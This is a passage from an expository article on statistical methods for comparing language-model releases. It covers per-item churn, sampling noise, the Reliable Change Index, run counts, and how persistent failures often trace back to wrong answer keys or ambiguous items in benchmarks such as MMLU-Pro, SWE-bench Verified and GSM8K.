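Independent mistakes would not produce this pattern. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps would complete 10 steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, 69 steps in half of them, and 138 steps in a quarter. Its accuracy would decline gradually, and most of its wrong counts would be off by only a few. Dai and Fan conclude that models count using a limited set of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers. The sudden failure, which a test at a single length could not have revealed, is good evidence for this.

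Dai and Fan also found that newer models can often count further. Versions trained to reason used several times as many tokens as their counterparts, but could count only slightly further or not as far. They conclude more broadly that models can't follow simple rules reliably over many steps. This test alone can't support so broad a conclusion, since a model with access to tools could count the items by running a short program.

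A later version of the paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), estimates the limit differently. It assumes that a model gives exact answers at a rate p₁ above 50% up to a length τ, and at a rate p₂ below 50% beyond it. It then finds the τ that best fits all of the model's answers. Without the requirement that the rates fall on opposite sides of 50%, the method could wrongly identify a small decline from 100% to 95% as the limit when there are several hundred answers.

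Using all the answers also makes the estimate less dependent on how many lengths the tester tries. When the researchers kept only every fifth answer, the estimated limit fell by a median of 2 items. The position of the first wrong answer rose by a median of 4 and an average of 12, because testing fewer lengths can miss early mistakes. Two releases could therefore seem to have different limits just because the tester tried more lengths with one of them.

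### Rare failures in nearly solved arithmetic

A curve can still miss failures that depend on particular numbers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for such failures in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using arithmetic templates on which the models already score close to perfect. On one template, about 82% of Gemini's failures came from certain input values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. The other models' failures were also concentrated on a small share of the possible inputs.

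An ordinary random sample will often miss such failures. If a model fails on one in 1,000 versions of a problem, there is an 82% chance that 200 random versions contain none of its failures (0.999²⁰⁰). Measuring very low failure rates requires an enormous number of runs. To estimate a failure rate p of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error s of 1 in a million, a tester needs about

p / s² = 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)² = 10,000,000 runs.

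Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by choosing failure-prone inputs more often. A 156-fold reduction would bring the ten million runs down to about 64,000. The tester has to give the failure-prone inputs less weight when estimating the failure rate, or the estimate will be too high.

So when comparing releases, new numbers in the same template don't always test the same failure. If the older release gets 35 × 43 wrong and the newer one is tested only on other numbers, a perfect score doesn't show that the failure was fixed. The tester also has to repeat the inputs that caused the earlier failures, although this brings back the risk of leakage.

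### Comparisons across releases

Most of these studies compare models that were available at about the same time. Kim and colleagues tested three unrelated models, and the GSM-Symbolic re-evaluation compares each model's results on original and altered questions. The studies using trivial puzzles and the counting test cover older and newer models, but they report overall scores or limits, not which items the newer models still got wrong.

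*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) compares three successive OpenAI releases at the same reasoning effort. The benchmark has 300 puzzles in 20 varieties, including sudoku, drawn from a collection of 62,231 on a Japanese community site. People wrote the puzzles rather than generating them from a rule, but the solutions rarely appear online. A program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution.

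At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 18 puzzles (6.0%), GPT-5.1 solved 23 (7.7%), and GPT-5.2 solved 28 (9.3%), whereas scores on SimpleBench reportedly fell across these releases. But each model had only one attempt per puzzle, so the strength of the evidence depends on which puzzles they solved. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if GPT-5.2 solved all 18 of GPT-5's puzzles and ten more, but it could fairly easily explain the difference if GPT-5.2 solved 22 that GPT-5 had missed and failed 12 that GPT-5 had solved. Waugh published the result of every run, so anyone can check this.

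Reasoning effort had a much larger effect than these two updates. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles without reasoning and 27.0% at the highest effort, even though 35% of its requests at that setting failed before it gave an answer. Anthropic's models improved more between releases. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18 puzzles (6.0%) and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82 (27.3%). This increase is far too large to be due to chance.

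For 49% of the puzzles, no model found a solution, either in a single answer or when it could make moves and check the board. Each puzzle has a verified solution, so a wrong answer key is a much less likely explanation here than for the three BrainBench questions that every model missed.

These puzzles also show that length is not always a good measure of difficulty. The number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variance in how often models solved a puzzle. The compressibility of the move list, measured with a standard program, explained 39%, perhaps because repetitive solutions are easier to continue. Plotting success against the number of moves for puzzles like these would mix easy and hard ones at every length, which could hide a failure threshold.

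## How much of the change between two releases is noise?

A model that samples its answers can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. So if a tester runs the old and new releases once each, some items will seem fixed or broken even if both releases are equally good at every item.

### How chance creates fixes

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 items correctly with probability 0.9, and a tester runs it twice. The first run produces about 100 failures, and the second run passes about 90 of them. The second run also fails about 90 of the 900 items that the first run passed, so the score stays about the same. To a tester who believed the second run came from a new release, the update would seem to have fixed about 90 items and broken about 90 others.

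| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First run right** | Lasting success (810) | Negative flip (90) |
| **First run wrong** | Fix (90) | Persistent failure (10) |

Real benchmarks mix stable and unstable failures. Suppose instead that the model always fails 50 of the items and passes each of the other 950 with probability 0.95. About 97 items fail in the first run, 47 of them by chance. In a second run, the 50 stable failures recur, but only two or three of the other 47 do. About 54% of the first run's failures therefore recur, so a tester who retests just those items on a new release would see almost half of them pass even if the model had not improved.

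If you select items because the model failed them, you select partly for difficulty and partly for bad luck. The bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run, so the score on those items tends to rise even if the model hasn't improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Running the old release several times before selecting items reduces the effect. In the mixed benchmark, about 52 items fail twice in a row, and 96% of those fail a third time. Alternatively, the tester can select items with one run, then run the old release on them again. If the old release passes 45 of the 97 selected items the second time and the new release passes 60, the gain is 15 items, not 60.

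### How chance creates persistent failures

The opposite mistake is to take repeated bad luck for a lasting weakness. Suppose four successive releases each fail every one of 1,000 items with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With one run per release, the number of items that all four fail is about

1,000 × 0.3⁴ = 8.1.

A tester could report these eight items as failures that persisted through three updates, even though every release answers them correctly 70% of the time. With two runs per release, the expected number of items that fail every run drops to 0.07.

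A stable score can hide such noise, because chance passes on some items offset chance failures on others. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with particle physics software, ran ten models five times each under identical settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a model's average score was only about 0.013. Yet in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

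### The Reliable Change Index

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology to separate real changes from noise. Therapists use the index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. Cacioli treated each benchmark item as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements.

The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small open-weight models answered every question ten times. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (a minor update) and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off (a new generation).

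If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the ten answers that the old and new release get right, the index for an item is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff,

where S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r).

SD(p) is the standard deviation of a model's success rates across items. The reliability r measures how well results from one half of the runs agree with results from the other half. SEM is the resulting measurement error for one release, and S_diff combines the errors of both releases. Cacioli called a change reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

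For the Llama pair, the two errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff was 0.085. If Llama 3 answers an item correctly four times in ten and Llama 3.1 seven times in ten, the index is 0.3/0.085 = 3.5, which counts as a reliable improvement. A rise from four in ten to five in ten gives an index of 1.2, which doesn't count.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
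| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points therefore hid churn of 21% and 28%. The median reliable change was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, so half of Qwen's changed items went from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse.

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with one run per release at temperature 0. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed items (42%). They flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change in the repeated runs. The abstract describes this 25% as a share of unchanged items, but it is a share of flagged items. About 5% of unchanged items were falsely flagged.

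### Does the index set the bar high enough?

The index uses one measurement error for all items, which makes it too lenient for items of medium difficulty. Most items in the study had no visible noise. Llama 3 got 906 items wrong in all ten runs and 524 right in all ten. These items lower the average error, so a difference of two correct answers in ten is enough to count as reliable. But if both releases have a 50% chance of getting an item right, they will differ by at least that much in about half of comparisons.

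Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, would be much stricter near the middle of the range. Under it, a change from two to eight right answers out of ten would count as reliable, but a change from three to seven would not. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error estimate for all items is a simplification, but reports that even more changes counted as reliable when the error was estimated separately by difficulty. The large changes would pass Fisher's test, but many of the small ones probably would not.

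The paper also gives two different totals for Llama's churn. It reports 21.3%, or 426 items, but elsewhere lists 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, which add up to 591 items, or almost 30%. With the larger total, Llama's minor update would have slightly more churn than the new generation of Qwen.

To test whether chance could explain the changes, Cacioli shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times. In 95% of shuffles, Llama had at most 229 changes in either direction, and both of its actual counts were higher. Qwen's limit was 299, which its 306 improvements exceeded but its 254 deteriorations did not. The paper concludes that shuffling labels alone could produce that many deteriorations.

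Judging by the limits, this check seems to have tested the direction of the changes, not their number. If a coin flip decides whether each of Qwen's 560 changed items improved or got worse, each group has 280 items on average and at most about 299 in 95% of cases. The same calculation for 426 items gives about 230, almost exactly Llama's limit. The shuffles therefore seem to have moved all ten answers to an item together, which can reverse a change but can't make it smaller.

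This kind of check can't show whether churn exceeds what noise would produce. Qwen's improvements and deteriorations could not both have passed it, because that would take at least 600 changes, 300 in each group. Llama's counts passed only because they come from the larger total, while the limit matches the smaller one.

Differences between subjects are better evidence that some of the churn is real. Llama 3.1 gained in three subjects but lost in physics, while Qwen3 gained in three and lost in law. Random noise would not favor particular subjects. Noise can, however, help explain why the new releases tended to do better on items the old ones mostly got wrong and worse on items they mostly got right, as regression to the mean predicts.

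### The items that the index leaves out

Cacioli's detailed analysis excluded items that both releases always got right or always got wrong, because the index can't detect a change in them. This removed 1,048 items from the Llama comparison and 1,348 from the Qwen comparison. A study of churn can leave these items out, but they include the most stable persistent failures.

We can estimate the number of persistent failures from the published counts. Llama 3 got 524 items right in every run, so at most 524 of the 1,048 excluded items can be ones that both releases always got right. Both releases got the remaining items, at least 524, wrong in all 20 runs. The same subtraction gives at least 585 for Qwen. Persistent failures therefore make up more than a quarter of the benchmark.

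Even 20 wrong answers to a question don't prove that a model can never answer it correctly. With ten options per question, a model that guesses has a 12% chance of missing the same question 20 times in a row. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions.

### Fifty runs of three GPT releases

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with commercial models and a stricter test. Xu and Wu ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same reasoning effort. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was significant under Fisher's test, corrected for the number of questions.

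In all nine comparisons, which covered three benchmarks and three pairs of releases, the newer model did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 but did reliably better on 9%. Churn ranged from 12% to 24% across the nine comparisons. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so an ordinary benchmark would probably show less churn.

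Xu and Wu's shuffling check tests the amount of change by pooling an item's 100 answers from two releases and randomly reassigning them to the releases. In at least 95% of shuffles, no item counted as changed. Xu and Wu take this as a noise floor of zero, but their correction for multiple tests practically guarantees the result, because it limits the chance of any false finding to 5% when nothing has changed. When some items have changed, the correction allows up to about 5% of the flagged items to be false, which would be at most about 23 of the 457 changes they found.

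The study also most directly measures how much of an apparent change is noise. To simulate running each model once, Xu and Wu drew one random answer for each item in each release. They then compared the resulting flips with the classification from 50 runs. The table covers all nine comparisons.

| Result from 50 runs | Single runs show a fix | Single runs show a negative flip | Single runs show no change |
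|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 120 | 8 | 127 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10 | 87 | 105 |
| Practically unchanged | 25 | 26 | 1,817 |
| Inconclusive | 66 | 54 | 255 |

About half of the 175 negative flips in single runs (87) were reliable deteriorations. At least 26 were noise for practical purposes, and eight occurred on items where the new release was better. Single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable deteriorations. A list of negative flips from single runs is therefore a poor guide to which items an update has broken, even though the number of flips is close to the number of reliable deteriorations.

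### Negative flips from retraining

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most sampling noise, but training also involves chance. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT-base on seven tasks, changing only the random seed. On average, 4.31% of all items went from right to wrong (negative flips), ranging from 1.95% to 11.43%. When they replaced BERT-base with BERT-large, 4.57% went from right to wrong. Most of the negative flips after that upgrade may therefore have had little to do with the larger model.

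In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended this work from classifiers like BERT to large language models that generate text. They trained small add-ons called adapters to specialize successive models in a task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, but 10.27% of the items were negative flips. Another 10.44% must therefore have changed from wrong to right.

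Part of this churn could come from retraining the adapter. In a related experiment, three training runs with different seeds had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. But runs with similar accuracy can still get different items right, as the BERT results show.

The choice of measure can also inflate the number of negative flips. For dialogue summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in a word-overlap score as a negative flip. With the same update, 49% of the summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. Two equally good models would produce about the same percentage, because each summary from the second model is about as likely to score lower as higher.

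Their remedy is to train the new adapter to imitate the new model on tokens it already predicts correctly and the old model on those it gets wrong. On HellaSwag, this cut negative flips by 41%, to 6.10% of items. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so there were fewer errors overall. Negative flips fell less as a share of the new model's errors, from 38% to 30%.

### Can anything predict a negative flip?

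If users could tell which answers an update was likely to break, they could send those requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested warning signals on six pairs of open-weight models and six benchmarks. Some signals measure how confident one model is in its answer. Others compare the two models, for example by measuring how much less probability the old model assigns to the new model's text. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random negative flip (an item the update broke) above a random other item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

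The best signal for predicting negative flips varied by task. For multiple-choice questions, it was the new model's confidence. For code and the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, comparing the models more often added useful information. Negative flips were not limited to questions that were hard for the old model. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the old model's low confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro (0.81), but worse than guessing on a set of programming tasks (0.45).

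The new model's confidence is much worse at identifying negative flips when we don't know which answers the old model got right. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 0.82 to 0.85 among items the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all items. In the first group, every error by the new model is a negative flip, and low confidence is a good sign of an error. In the full set, low confidence also picks out persistent failures, where going back to the old model would not help.

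Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three test cases. Only one case showed a clear net gain, which was three out of 164 programming tasks (1.8 points). They identified the flips from one run per model at temperature 0. If about a quarter of those flips were noise, as in Cacioli's comparison of Llama models, even a perfect warning signal would score below 1.

### Relevance judgments across releases

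Search engines use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, so a negative flip can change the outcome of an evaluation that relies on those grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested 23 releases from six model lines against human grades from 0 to 3, with fixed prompts and the temperature set to 0. Newer releases did not consistently agree better with the human grades.

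The paper describes its regression rates as the share of previously correct judgments that an update got wrong, but the figures are only consistent if they are shares of all judgments. Between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, the rate was 28.0% with a simple prompt called UMBRELA. Exact agreement with people fell from about 58% to 37%, so the update must have lost at least a third of the correct judgments, which is more than 28.0%. The table converts four of the rates to shares of previously correct judgments, using the older releases' agreement with people on the two datasets.

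| Update (UMBRELA prompt) | Negative flips among all judgments | Approximate share of the old release's correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 5% |

Llama 3.1 agreed with people much more often than Llama 3, yet it lost more than a quarter of the older model's correct judgments. The paper also warns that going back to an older model is worse than upgrading, since returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose 21.8% of all judgments, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. But the difference between these figures is the upgrade's gain in accuracy, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy scores.

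To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that agreement had a standard deviation below 0.1 points. They conclude that the changes between releases are real. This is very likely right for the larger rates, but a stable average is weaker evidence that the smallest ones are real. Suppose there are 9,000 judgments, and 300 of them are coin flips between a right and a wrong grade. The standard deviation would be below 0.1 points, but about 75 judgments would go from right to wrong between two runs of the same model. That is 0.8% of all judgments, a third of the rate between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

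A more complex prompt, EXAM, has the model grade a passage against a list of questions. It raised the regression rate between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%, but lowered the rate between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini from 28.0% to 11.5%. The regression rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the models being compared.

### More runs or more items?

Rerunning the same problems does little to make an average score more precise. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty of a score by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the benchmark, and only adding new problems reduces that part.

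Repeated answers to the same item also don't count as new items. Suppose an update produces 24 fixes and 8 negative flips. If fixes and negative flips were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 0.7% of cases, so the gain is probably real. Running both releases ten times at temperature 0 could raise the counts to 240 and 80, but this wouldn't strengthen the evidence because, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out, the extra runs would only repeat the same answers.

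A tester can find out whether a comparison raises false alarms by applying it to two samples from the same release. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with a check that an agent had to pass before an update. The check raised at least one false alarm in 98% of these same-release comparisons. It treated every turn of a conversation as independent, so a few heavy users could shift a result.

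### How many runs an item needs

For claims about individual items, the number of runs depends on which failure rate the tester wants to exclude. An item that fails with probability f fails n independent runs in a row with probability fⁿ. To keep this below 5%, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln f.

In a benchmark of N items, as many as N × fⁿ could fail all n runs by chance. The table gives the number of runs for one item and for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

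| Failure rate to exclude | Runs for one item | Runs for fewer than one chance result in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 70% | 9 | 20 |
| 90% | 29 | 66 |

If a model fails an item five times in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that it fails that item more than half the time. The tester would need far more runs to claim that the model almost never gets it right.

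The same reasoning applies to fixes. If a new release still fails an item with probability g, it passes n times in a row with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 passes in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

Measuring a partial change also takes many runs. A tester needs about 93 runs of each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in an item's success rate from 50% to 70%. This is why up to a quarter of the items in some of Xu and Wu's comparisons were still inconclusive after 50 runs.

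Searching for persistent failures takes far fewer runs, because the tester can drop an item as soon as the model gets it right once. In the mixed benchmark with 50 stable failures, running every item five times would take 5,000 runs. Repeating only the items that have failed every run so far takes about 1,250 runs and finds the same 50 failures.

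## When is a persistent failure the benchmark's own error?

Repeated runs can rule out chance as the cause of a failure, but they can't reveal a wrong answer key. If the key for the library problem lists 10 boxes when the correct answer is 12, every model that answers 12 will be marked wrong in every run and every release. The items that all models fail will therefore include miskeyed items as well as hard ones.

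### How a search for failures collects wrong keys

Suppose a tester keeps only the items that every model fails and calls them survivors. Let π be the share of wrong keys in the whole benchmark, c the share of miskeyed items that survive, and f the share of all items that survive. A benchmark of N items then has πN wrong keys, of which πcN survive, and fN survivors in total. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is

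θ = πcN / fN = πc/f.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items with 30 wrong keys. If 95% of the miskeyed items and 2% of the 970 sound ones survive, there are 28.5 miskeyed and 19.4 sound survivors, or about 48 in all. This gives

θ = 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.0479 = 0.595.

Only 3% of the answer keys are wrong, but they account for about 60% of the 48 persistent failures. A reviewer who checked just those 48 items would find nearly all the wrong keys.

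Some miskeyed items don't show up as persistent failures, because a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If whoever wrote the library problem forgot to carry the ten, a model that also forgets is marked correct.

As models improve, the share of wrong keys among survivors grows, even if the benchmark doesn't change. In the table, the 30 wrong keys and their 95% survival rate stay fixed, and only the number of sound items that all the models fail changes.

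| Sound items that every model fails | Survivors | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 417 | 7% |
| 10% | 126 | 23% |
| 2% | 48 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 33 | 85% |

Since c can't exceed 1, θ can't exceed π/f. This limit is useful when many failures persist. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both missed at least 26% of Cacioli's MMLU-Pro questions in all 20 runs. Even if 5% of the answer keys were wrong, they could explain at most 0.05/0.26, or 19%, of those failures. The limit doesn't help with the three BrainBench questions that all eight models missed. They make up 3% of the benchmark, so a 3% error rate would be enough to explain all of them.

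### Wrong labels among hard images

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could check the original labels. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison got 1,892 images wrong. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Using the other relabeling, the share among images that all 66 classifiers got wrong was 69%.

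Solving the formula for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. So for about four in five mislabeled images, at least one of the 66 classifiers matched the wrong label, perhaps because the classifiers had learned from training images with similar mistakes. But all 66 missed the label on fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled images, which is why most of the images they all missed were still mislabeled ones.

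Another 26% of the survivors were not clearly hard either. They had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% showed a single kind of object, correctly labeled, that no classifier recognized.

The effect was much weaker for ImageNet-A, a benchmark of images that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's selection rule to ordinary ImageNet images, 24.1% of the images it kept had wrong labels, far below the 60.4% predicted by a curve fitted to other screens. The rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories. This restriction cut the share of images kept from 6.9% to 2.3%, but the share of those with wrong labels fell only from 28% to 24.1%. The screen therefore selected for errors less strongly than the small number of images it kept suggested, though the share of wrong labels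 was still well above the 6.5% found across those 200 categories.

One annotator judged 140 images from the published ImageNet-A and found wrong labels in 10% of them, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. Another 60 images were too unclear for the annotator to judge, so the true share could be higher. The benchmark's builders had people select clear images after the screen, which may have removed many errors.

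The formula also applies to text benchmarks, but Guo's percentages may not hold for them. ImageNet has labeling problems of its own, such as pictures that contain several objects, and text benchmarks may have far fewer wrong answer keys. Guo's curve did not transfer reliably even between image collections. On a newer version of ImageNet, it predicted that 46% of the images left after the strictest screen would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 67%. Guo's data are not yet public, and a companion paper on text benchmarks is still in preparation. Studies that directly check the answer keys of language benchmarks are therefore better evidence for language models.

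### Flawed items in language benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks and called the results "platinum benchmarks". They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys and removed flawed questions.

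The table shows the average number of errors per model on three of the benchmarks. SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and the Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The share of errors caused by the benchmark varies too much for a single correction to suit all three. Most flaws in the arithmetic sets were in the questions, not the answer keys. In a sample of 300 GSM8K problems, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 and corrected the answer key for one. Those 27 problems are 9% of the sample, although their paper also gives a figure of 5%. One removed problem starts with ten cow stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

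Tests of code can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported. At least 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

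The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too narrow and rejected working solutions. In one, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. For example, one task describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other problems.

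If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there would have been little progress left to measure. However, the audit doesn't show how much more common flaws are among failures than among successes, because OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

Some models pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning trace from a later version of the software. In a comparison of releases, such a pass would look like a fix, though the newer model may only have remembered more about the project.

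OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, OpenAI later found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too.

Problems written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it put the share at 42% in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If each of those errors had made the expected answer wrong or impossible to work out, a perfect solver would have scored at most 58% on the old version.

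Scores rose for all models after the correction, while their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest. These scores can't show how much the correction alone contributed, because that would require scores for the same model on both versions. A tester therefore should not compare an old release's score on the first version with a new release's score on the second. If the old answers are still available, the tester can regrade them with the corrected keys, leaving out any problem whose wording has changed.

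### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Reviewing every item by hand takes a lot of work, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the models' answers to flag suspicious answer keys. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, estimates each test taker's skill and each question's properties at the same time.

On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. On a miskeyed item, they should match it less often, because they are more likely to find the right answer. Land and Bikel describe the probability that a model with skill s matches the key as

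P = g + (u − g) × S(a(s − b)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the probability changes with skill. The probability approaches g for very weak models and u for very strong ones. Land and Bikel first estimate each model's skill, mostly from items on which better models do better. They then fit each item with u fixed at 1 and again with u fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second fit is better.

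The table shows how often a weak model (s = −2) and a strong one (s = 2) would match the answer key on a two-option item with g = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0.

| Version | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, as for a correct key | 56% | 94% |
| u = 0, as for a wrong key | 44% | 6% |

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. One flagged item asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options. The key lists 150, which would be right if Nancy ate only one a day.

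The method flagged 874 items, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them to be miskeyed or a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving out matters of taste, it judged 95% to be miskeyed. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the more suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 recognized many real errors but sometimes judged a key correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

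The method needs some variation in the answers, so it can't assess an item that every model misses. Apart from six models built only to score answers, all the models missed the same 27 items. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and classified 22 as miskeyed and five as matters of taste, which leaves no genuine failures. In one item, the answer key ranks a one-sentence summary of how to cook snails above a full recipe. But nearly all 27 items involve choosing the best of several responses, and several are variants of the same prompt, so the result may not apply to questions with a single correct answer.

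When models share a misconception, their answers can show the same pattern as when the key is wrong. On some hard questions, weaker models guess and sometimes match the key, while stronger models agree on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel think this explains why the method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They assumed its keys were right because experts had written and validated the questions. A reviewer can therefore use the pattern to choose which questions to check, but someone still has to solve them to find out whether the key is wrong.

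Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the suspicious answer keys on preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's answers, but Land and Bikel could not check this.

Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. One physics problem is to find the length of the path that a hawk's dropped prey takes as it falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The right answer is 209.1 meters. The answer key became 198.7 meters when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, and another benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the mistake. Failing this question on both benchmarks is therefore not two separate pieces of evidence that a model has a weakness.

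### Ambiguous questions

A miskeyed question has a right answer, and correcting the key makes it usable again. An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, so no single key is fair. In one GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage from 5 to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $15, "and each hour after that is twice the cost". If each later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays

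15 + 30 + 30 = $75.

If the price doubles every hour, he pays

15 + 30 + 60 = $105.

The answer key lists $75, but 107 of 134 models chose $105, including all the leading reasoning models. Land and Bikel consider the doubling reading more natural. A series of releases that all answer $105 would persistently fail this item without reasoning incorrectly. If a later release answered $75, the apparent fix would only be a change of interpretation.

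A search for questions that models fail will turn up disputed questions as well as wrong answer keys. Guo tested this on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. The official answer is the most common one, and Guo called a question disputed if fewer than half of the people gave that answer. By this measure, 19% of all questions were disputed, compared with 66% of those that six models all failed. A disputed question needs a closer look before it counts as a model failure, though it isn't necessarily ambiguous, since some people may have answered carelessly.

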